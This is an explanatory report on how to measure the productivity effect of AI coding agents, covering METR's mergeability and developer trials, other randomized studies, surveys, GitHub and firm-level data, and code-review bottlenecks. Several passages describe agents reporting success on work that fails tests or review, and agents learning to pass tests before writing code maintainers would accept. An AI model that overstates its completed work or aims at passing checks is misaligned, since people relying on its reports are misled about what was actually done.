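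The reviewers also have to judge both kinds of work without knowing who wrote it. Otherwise, a maintainer who distrusts AI might reject an agent's patch for a flaw she would forgive in a colleague's. METR didn't tell its reviewers where each patch came from, but concedes they might have guessed. AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and a maintainer might remember a human patch the project had merged.

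METR made the task easier for the agents by telling reviewers not to mark a patch down for missing tests and by removing debugging files the agents had left behind. But it also gave each agent only one attempt, which was a much bigger disadvantage, since a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and improves the patch. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code, and it warns against reading the study as an equal contest between AI and people.

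A fair comparison would give agents and people the same issues, reviewers and number of feedback rounds, and would record the total time until each patch was accepted. METR suggests a study like this. It would measure speed directly because it would include the time both sides spend on corrections.

### After the merge

A careful reviewer can miss a bug that appears only when thousands of people use the software. The strongest standard is therefore whether the change still works months later. Companies can partly track this by measuring the share of changes they revert.

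This standard also has drawbacks. A team may remove good code because it has dropped the feature, so the survival rate of an agent's code means little unless it is compared with the rate for human code of the same age and kind. New models also arrive every few months, so by the time a six-month survival rate is available, many programmers have already replaced the agent it describes.

### One hundred attempts and three completion rates

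Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs that would each take her two hours, or 200 hours in all. She gives every job to an agent and spends ten minutes writing instructions for each. The agent reports success on 95 jobs. Of those, 70 pass the tests, and a maintainer would merge 35. She spends 20 minutes reviewing each patch that passes the tests, and she does every uncompleted job by hand.

| Standard | Completion rate | Human working time | Speedup |
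|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success | 95% | 27 hours | 7.5x |
| The tests pass | 70% | 77 hours | 2.6x |
| A maintainer would merge it | 35% | 170 hours | 1.2x |

The agent did the same work in all three rows. The 7.5x figure is accurate for the time she spends if she takes the agent's word for everything, but a maintainer would reject 60 of the 95 changes she accepts. In the 2.6x row, a maintainer would reject half of the accepted changes.

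The 1.2x speedup is probably too low, because it is based on her throwing away every rejected patch. If she instead repairs the 35 patches that passed the tests but failed review, at 40 minutes each (a third of the original time, as in METR's estimate), her total falls to 123 hours and the speedup rises to 1.6x.

The comparison is still unfair because the 200 hours assume that her own patches need no review. If a maintainer also spends 20 minutes reviewing each of those patches and rejects 32% of them, as in METR's control group, and each rejected patch takes 40 minutes to repair, the work by hand takes about 255 hours. The work with the agent takes about 140 hours, including review and repair for the 30 jobs she does herself, so the speedup is 1.8x. Applying the stricter standard only to the agent would have understated its advantage.

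### Work that no test can mark

Experts can need a long time to judge some kinds of work, such as choosing which of three designs will be easiest to extend or which experiment is worth running. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. This may help explain why agents learned to pass tests before learning to write patches that maintainers want.

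The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs.

Press accounts of the result differ in emphasis. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal also reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both reports can be right if the bar was lower than what METR would need to adopt a design. A completion rate of zero and a marginal pass would then describe the same designs, and a reader who saw only one would misjudge either the current level or the rate of progress.

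In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The material was probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that METR (2026) had used two months earlier to evaluate Opus 5.5. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) describes it as a set of more than a thousand arguments from decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and researchers compare the two sets of scores.

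There are no known correct answers here, so success means agreeing with experts. Because experts also disagree with one another, a model's score should be compared with the agreement between two experts, much as METR compared the acceptance rate for agents' patches with the 68% rate for human ones.

Todd argues that being worse at tasks without automatic checks doesn't mean that models are improving slowly at them. On LMCA, the trend since 2023 would have models matching human experts in the first half of 2028. The trend might not last, but the improvement in METR's ratings of evaluation designs also suggests that models are getting better at these tasks. Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

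Adding more expert-graded work is expensive because experts must spend hours reading the designs from each new model's evaluation, whereas a set of tests can mark thousands of attempts overnight. Published comparisons will therefore probably keep covering mostly work that a program can check, which is also the work agents do best.

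## Comparing developers with and without AI

To measure how AI affects programming speed, a company needs to know how long the same finished work would have taken without it. Nobody can observe this, because a programmer who has fixed a bug with an agent can't fix it again by hand without already knowing the answer. Researchers have to compare different tasks or different people instead, and the comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise similar.

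### Why researchers assign AI at random

Enthusiasts adopt AI tools early, and most people give an agent the tasks that suit it. If programmers with AI finish more work, the cause may be AI, the kind of person who adopts it, or the kind of task they use it for. Randomly choosing who may use AI, or on which tasks, removes this selection effect. With enough people or tasks, the two groups become alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded.

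*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers three companies that gave randomly chosen programmers early access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. It also estimates the effect without using the random assignment, by tracking how output changed once a programmer adopted the tool. That method put the gain in pull requests at 8% at Microsoft and 53% at the consulting firm Accenture, compared with 27% and 18% using the random assignment. All of these estimates are noisy, but the simpler method seems to have been too low at Microsoft and too high at Accenture, so subtracting a standard amount would not correct it.

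If researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, every programmer does some tasks each way. Comparing programmers with themselves largely cancels out differences in skill, and the programmers do their ordinary work. But they know about the random assignment in advance and can leave out of the study any tasks they don't want to do without AI.

When a trial randomly assigns people, each programmer is allowed to use AI either for all their work or for none of it. Those with AI can reorganise their whole week around the tools, and researchers can count everything each programmer produces. However, people who rely on AI may refuse to join because they might have to spend months without it. Differences between programmers also make the results noisy. Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 programmers and found an overall gain of 26%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about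 6% to 46%, partly because many people who could use Copilot didn't. METR's first trial randomised each task instead and got an interval of about the same width from 16 programmers.

Researchers can also give everyone the same task. Nobody can then hold back a task or quietly make it bigger, and a program can check the answers. But a task that people new to the code can finish in an hour is usually small and self-contained, so the result may not apply to work on a codebase that someone has worked on for years.

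### METR's trial in early 2025

For METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. On average, the programmers had each made 1,500 commits to their project.

The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, splitting long ones into pieces of two hours or less. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI, allowing it for 136 tasks and forbidding it for 110. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, sent their changes through the project's usual review, and reported how long they worked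 before and after that review.

Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less | 1.6x |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less | 1.6x |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.3x |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
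| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the trial only just ruled out no effect. The unadjusted gap between the average times was larger, at 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts the programmers had made before the coin flips. Becker and colleagues used those forecasts to avoid exaggerating the slowdown.

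The screen recordings show that with AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it.

Although nobody had to use AI, Becker and colleagues think the programmers kept using it mainly because they didn't notice it was slowing them down. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may have been worth a little extra time to them, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

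The most common objection to the trial was that the participants were new to the tool. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI didn't change the result. Critics replied that only one of the 16 had more than about 50 hours' experience with Cursor, so the trial couldn't detect a skill that takes longer to learn. That seems right to me, and it limits what we can learn from the trial about expert users, but it doesn't change the result for programmers with ordinary experience at the time.

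Another worry was that AI led people to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but that difference could be due to chance, and AI slowed down the programmers who said their tasks had grown less than it slowed the others. Hourly pay gave nobody a reason to hurry, but it applied equally with and without AI. Paying per task would have rewarded people for splitting tasks or lowering their standards. Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out that people did the no-AI tasks first, while they were fresh.

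The slowdown was larger on tasks that the programmers knew well, and the programmers reported that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. Becker and colleagues therefore said that their results were compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### The second trial and the missing tasks

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

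The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22x, and the new ones took 4% less, or 1.04x. The interval for the new group ran from 15% less time to 9% more, and both groups' intervals include no change. METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

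Held-back tasks can hide much of the time AI saves, as in this invented example. A programmer has ten tasks. Eight are small fixes that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. The other two are tedious rewrites that each take 10 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI.

| Tasks | By hand | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small fixes | 16 hours | 14.4 hours | 1.1x |
| Two rewrites | 20 hours | 4 hours | 5x |
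| All ten | 36 hours | 18.4 hours | 2x |

If she submits only the small fixes, the trial measures a 1.1x speedup, although AI halves the time her whole month of work takes. METR notes that developers seem to withhold only a minority of tasks, which limits the bias. In this example, though, the withheld tasks are only a fifth of the total but take more than half of the hours by hand.

She can produce nearly the same error by submitting every task and then abandoning the rewrites that the coin flip assigns to be done without AI. The average finished task then takes 2 hours without AI and 1.84 hours with it, again a speedup of about 1.1x. Some programmers in METR's trial finished fewer of their no-AI tasks, and one finished none.

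Running several agents at once also distorts the measured times. If a programmer supervises three agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task, her record shows three hours of work instead of one, which makes AI look slower than it is.

Most of these problems push the estimate down, so METR regards its result as a likely lower bound on the speedup for these programmers. But one pushes it up, because some of the tasks that suit AI are ones nobody would have done by hand. If the programmer in the example would have skipped the two rewrites without AI, then AI didn't save her 16 hours on them, and the 2x overstates what she gained.

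An outside analyst used METR's published data to look for differences between tasks and between programmers. Overall, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where the programmer had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most saved about 25%. The analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the programmers were missing from the data, and that the missing ones resembled those that gained most. This raised the overall saving to about 20%, a 1.25x speedup.

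The true savings could be larger than that figure. The analyst chose settings that favoured large gains, but could only use gains that appeared in the data. A task that takes 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90%, far more than any group in the sample, and people held back exactly that kind of task. The analysis is better evidence that programmers can partly predict where AI will help them, which is why letting them choose the tasks biases the results so much.

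METR has considered several changes to its method. It could run short, intensive trials at higher pay, so that more people accept the no-AI condition. It could randomly assign each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, which would stop people holding back tasks but might make more people refuse to join. It could also return to fixed tasks, or rely more on records of ordinary work, which cover far more people but bring back the selection effects that random assignment removes.

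### Trials with fixed tasks or counted output

The most quoted figure for AI's effect on programming comes from a fixed-task trial in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot, then still an autocomplete tool. Participants could see the twelve tests their program had to pass, and they earned more for finishing faster, from $20 up to $160.

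Developers who wrote a basic web server with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time, which makes them 2.3 times as fast. The confidence interval ran from 21% to 89% less time, or about 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The averages include only people who finished, 35 in each group. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot. Becker and colleagues say that a basic web server is unlike most programming work and probably resembles a lot of the code the model was trained on.

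The three-company experiment measured ordinary work, but it had to count output because nobody timed the tasks. Across the companies, programmers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise this count without raising productivity, for example if people split their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that pull request size is probably stable within one company because coworkers share habits. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that finished lines of code, but weaker for agents that open pull requests themselves.

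Many of the programmers offered Copilot ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails months later. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate Copilot's effect on those who used it. If 40% of the programmers offered a tool use it and the whole group's output rises by 10%, the users' output must have risen by 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25%, assuming the offer does nothing for those who ignore it. The scaling also magnifies any random error, which is one reason the interval was so wide.

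Microsoft ended its experiment early, in April 2023, because programmers in the comparison group had heard about AI tools and were asking for them. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that abandoned experiment would lower the overall gain from 26% to 21%.

Keeping people from using AI had become a severe problem by the time of Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The study tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them, using two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of the participants had used. In the first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a clean comparison.

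In the main trial, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete their programming tasks. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The time limit reduced the measured gap, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others.

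A small change to the instructions may explain why the main trial found no clear speed advantage for AI. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. Recordings showed that people without AI were getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it for the main trial. Speed also depended on how people used AI. The four who let it write everything averaged 19.5 minutes, while the four who kept asking it to find their mistakes averaged 31.

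*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), the newest of these experiments, tested an agent on specialised work. It involved four engineers at a company that programs industrial robots and took place on two days, eight weeks apart. The engineers worked on six kinds of task taken from real projects, each with a time limit of 30 to 60 minutes. On each day, half of the engineers used the agent in the morning and the other half in the afternoon. The groups swapped on the second day, so that everyone could do each kind of task once with the agent and once without it, with a different version of the task each time.

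The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The agent did comparably well only on tasks that required generating long, repetitive sequences of robot movements. The team lead, who knew which solutions came from the agent, also rated the agent's solutions lower on average.

This was a hard test for the agent. The company's customers don't allow their code to leave the building, so the agent ran on an older open model on a single local chip, far behind the best models of 2026. It also couldn't see the simulation that the engineers use to check a robot's movements. The engineers gave it even trivial edits, such as removing a comma, and the long conversations that followed led it away from correct solutions. Fares and Herbold gave the agent the programming manual before the second day, and its code then broke the company's rules 16 times instead of 25.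 People are still learning the tool in a one-day experiment, so this small study can't show how much of the gap would close with practice.

These trials are hard to combine partly because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five of them.

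| Trial | People | How AI was assigned | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | by person, one fixed task | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 employees | by person or team, ordinary work | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source programmers | by task, ordinary work | 19% more time |
| METR, from August 2025 | 57 open-source programmers | by task, ordinary work | 18% and 4% less time, unreliable |
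| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | by person, two fixed tasks | about 8% less time, possibly chance |
| Fares and Herbold | 4 robotics engineers | everyone did both, fixed tasks | 4 of 21 tasks finished, against 14 of 21 |

None of these trials tested the strongest agents of late 2026 on ordinary work. The rows in the table also differ in people, tasks and tools, so they don't show a trend over time.

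### What people report

Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial, and nobody has to give up the tools. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, far more people than Anthropic's published staff polls covered. The median estimates were a 3x gain in speed and a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

Speed here means how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value means how much more useful the person's output is to them, their team or their managers. METR gives an example of how speed can increase far more than value. Someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the other 36 hours on everything else. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she can truthfully report that AI made her 3.9 times as fast.

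But without AI she would never have built the website. If it is worth as much to her team as five hours of her ordinary work, the value of her week has risen from 40 hours of ordinary work to 41, or by 2.5%. AI hasn't sped up the work she would have done anyway. Value can also rise by more than speed does, when AI makes possible an important project that nobody could have attempted before.

METR measured value by asking respondents for three estimates: how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR designed the last question so that the answers would be roughly the reciprocal of the answers about time. For example, someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should have answered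 about a half. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which suggests that people find these quantities hard to estimate. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027.

According to METR, its own trial in early 2025 was the only study that had both measured the speedup from AI and asked the same people about it. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%, an error of about 40 percentage points. They thought their speedup was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

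Dividing every self-report by 1.5 would be a mistake, because some understate the gain. The freelancers in the Copilot trial estimated a gain of 35%, well below the measured one. They had all done the same short, timed task, while METR's programmers had to imagine how long each of many different tasks would have taken without AI.

The gains reported in METR's survey could be too high for several reasons. People may count tasks like the website at the full time they would have taken by hand. Work that feels easier may also feel faster. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of them probably had strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported the most extreme gains in value. It could check the public work of two of them, and concluded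 that both had overstated their gains.

Part of the gap between surveys and trials is probably due to real progress in the tools, though. Most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, when agents could do much more. Trials may also miss the largest gains, as METR's second trial probably did. The true gain for the people in the survey could therefore be well above the trial results but still below 3x.

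METR also asked people how much they would give up to avoid losing AI for a month. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries and the answers varied enormously, with some people offering more than they earned. It suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that people have a reason to answer carefully.

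## Following extra code through to released software

The trials in the last section timed tasks or counted pull requests, but none followed the code through to release. In 2026, three research teams did so or came close, using records of programmers' ordinary work. AI was not assigned at random, so each team had to find another way to estimate what the programmers would have produced without it.

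### A match from the year before

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers with public work on GitHub. The autocomplete users subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete, and the agent users started using agents in 2025. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools in the study and who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier.

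Suppose a programmer first uses an agent on 10 June 2025. Her match is someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made about as many commits in the previous 11 weeks. If her weekly commits then rise from 10 to 25 and the match's rise from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 150% minus 20%, or 130%. The match must be active on the same calendar date because people often try a new tool when starting a busy period, and their output would have risen anyway.

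The matches come from the year before because many people who seem not to use AI in 2025 may be using it privately. The drawback is that the effects of anything else that changed between the two years are also attributed to AI.

The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. The last column adds the three percentages to the starting level.

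| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks from 17.3x in the first row to 1.3x in the last. Unattended agents, which open pull requests themselves but can't publish releases, are an exception. Their effect is larger on pull requests than on commits, and they have no effect in the last row.

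Demirer and colleagues got the 17.3x by adding up effects measured on different people, some in 2022 and some in 2025, each as a share of those people's own earlier output. The column is a reasonable picture of how the gain shrinks from stage to stage, but no group of programmers in the data wrote 17.3 times as many lines as before.

### Busy developers and placebo tools

The percentages also depend on the averaging method. Demirer and colleagues took the mean of each developer's percentage change, which gives a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time programmer. If one person goes from 2 commits a week to 6 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 105%, but their combined commits rise only 17%. In an appendix, Demirer and colleagues split the developers into ten groups by their output before adopting an agent. The gains were very large among the least productive developers and small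 among the most productive.

Demirer and colleagues also ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription, and Docker is a program that packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Any rise in output after someone adopts GitHub Pro probably reflects a busy period, since the subscription does little to speed up coding. Docker may itself raise output, so they treat its effect as an upper limit on the error from busy periods.

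| Weekly measure | Supervised agents, average | Supervised agents, busiest tenth | Docker, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +741% | −3% | +183% |
| Files touched | +187% | +11% | +68% |
| Commits | +109% | +12% | +23% |
| Pull requests opened | +65% | +9% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +26% | +7% | +4% |
| Releases | +20% | −1% | +12% |

For commits, the effect of agents is much larger than the placebo effect. Even if the whole Docker effect were error, a gain of about 86% would remain. The evidence for lines of code is less convincing, because adopting Docker or GitHub Pro also went with a rise of about 180%. The evidence is weakest for releases, where subtracting the Docker effect leaves a gain of about 8% from supervised agents, which could be due to chance. Autocomplete's effect on releases, 10%, is smaller than Docker's. The subtraction may remove too much, though, since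 some of the people who adopted Docker in 2025 were probably starting to use AI at the same time.

The column for the busiest tenth matters most to an employer, since professional programmers are more like that group than like occasional contributors. Commits by the busiest tenth rose by 12%, but their releases didn't rise. Generated files probably distort the figure for lines. Before adopting agents, developers in the sample changed an average of about 26,000 lines a week, while the median for each tool was at most about 1,600.

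The release figures come from a small part of the sample, because a percentage change can't be calculated from a starting level of zero. Of the roughly 17,300 people who adopted Claude Code, only 2,800 had a release to start from. The count is also coarse. For each week, Demirer and colleagues counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks put out a release. A developer who works on more projects will score higher even if each project releases as often as before.

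The data cover only public projects. Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal records and found that it identified 24% of the people who used GitHub's unattended agent, though it captured 73% of those people's use. The agents also date from 2025, and today's may have larger effects. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

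### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. The number of new iPhone apps was 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though the rise began in 2024, before agents were common. New apps in Google's Android store had been falling for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. There was no increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

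People did not use more new software as a result. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores where they measured use. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

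The share of apps that go unnoticed can grow without fewer apps finding users. If the number of new apps a month rose from 50,000 to 75,000 while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, 10,500 apps would reach ten ratings in both cases. The extra 25,000 apps would have added almost nothing, but they would not have displaced the others.

### The same question inside 718 firms

Public GitHub leaves out most of the software that companies write. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software lets managers track their engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including activity in code, calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list issues and mark them as resolved.

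Chen and Stratton compared firms that started using AI at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm between February and June and by 10% at the second, they would estimate that 10 points of the first firm's rise would have happened anyway and attribute the other 20 to agents. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It works only if the early adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the late ones. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because legal checks, security approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to growth.

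After firms adopted agents, they added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the effect on commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in the work firms finished after adopting agents. They counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is running in the live product, and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly, but the rises could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. A gain of 10% would still fit the data, and it would be worth a lot to a large company.

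Teams might also have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide a gain. To check, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for an issue, and the average predicted time did not change. They found no significant change in employment either, so firms don't seem to have kept output steady with fewer people.

### Why the two studies disagree about lines

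An agent raised lines of code by 741% in one study and 30% in the other. One reason for the difference is that a firm counts as having adopted agents when it starts using them, even if most of its programmers don't. If 30% of the programmers use an agent and double their lines, the firm's total rises by 30%. Chen and Stratton think this explains why their estimates are on the low side.

However, this can't be the whole explanation. For a 741% gain to shrink to 30% in this way, only about 4% of programmers could be using agents. Unattended agents were rare, but supervised agents were more common. According to Jellyfish's *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation*, about 44% of the company's customers had tried unattended agents in the previous three months, but these agents accounted for less than 0.2% of merged pull requests.

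The rest of the gap probably comes from who is in each sample. Employees write code for a living, so they resemble the busier developers on GitHub. In the three busiest tenths of the GitHub sample, supervised agents changed line counts by +52%, +14% and −3%, and Chen and Stratton's 30% falls within that range. Many GitHub developers had produced little code before adopting an agent, so one new project could multiply their total. Demirer and colleagues also counted deleted lines as well as added ones.

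The two studies' results are much closer for finished software, with a 20% rise in releases on GitHub and a rise of at most 12% in issues resolved at firms. The choice of sample affects the measured increase in lines of code far more than the increase in finished software.

### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

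The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The result was about the same for the 246 people who were there in both periods, so the increase doesn't come from hiring faster programmers.

It is harder to say how much of this came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 1.46x at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither was clearly different from no effect. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. He and colleagues place the true effect between about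 1.5x and 2.09x, because part of the rise reached everyone at once and they can't tell whether AI caused that part.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and then grew as she used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may partly be a result of high output, since people with more work can delegate more of it to an agent. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022. In older projects the rise was only 12%, which could be due to chance. METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed people down, also took place in large, old codebases.

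The company set no limit on AI use, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output rose much less, so the tool cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

### What a target does to the measure

In June 2025, managers at this company began counting pull requests, which had until then been a by-product of the work. People could raise the number without doing more, by splitting a change into three, submitting trivial edits or approving one another's work without reading it. He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

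They looked for signs that people were gaming the target and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, whereas splitting work into smaller pull requests would have had the opposite effect. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The jump on the date of the announcement was also small, whereas people gaming the target would probably have started right away.

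Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for features, but that increase is ambiguous. If an agent introduces a bug and someone repairs it the next week, the company counts two pull requests where a more careful programmer would have needed one. He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a fix than with a new feature, but they couldn't trace individual bugs.

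The company also changed its requirements for merging pull requests. The share reviewed by a person fell from about 89% before the target to 68% by the end, while the share checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages shows how much the result depends on the standard of review.

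| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.2 | 44.3 | 2.1x |
| Approved or commented on by a person | about 19 | about 30 | 1.6x |
| Commented on by a person | about 8 | about 9 | 1.1x |

The last row shows that "merged" meant something different at the end of the period than at the start. It does not measure useful output, because a good change may need no comments.

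The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one stayed flat or fell slightly, so he and colleagues found no sign of a sharp decline in quality. They claim no more than that, because someone has to notice a problem before anyone reverses the change, and fewer people were reading the code. The share is also a poor measure of whether code that works today will be hard to change next year.

### Review as a bottleneck

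Both studies of companies found signs that code review had become a bottleneck. At the company with the target, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of the same size by the same author. Across the 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer and involved more comments after a firm adopted agents, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects.

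Simple arithmetic shows why this limits the gain. Suppose a feature takes 40 hours of work, of which 12 hours (30%) are coding. The other 28 go on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes 1.5 hours instead of 12:

new total = 28 + 12 ÷ 8 = 29.5 hours

speedup = 40 ÷ 29.5 = 1.36x

If coding took no time, the total would be 28 hours and the speedup 1.43x. Making coding eight times as fast therefore gives nearly all of the possible gain, and a much better coding agent would add little. Extra review can easily cancel that gain. If the agent's code needs three more hours of checking, the speedup falls to 1.23x, and with 10.5 more hours it disappears.

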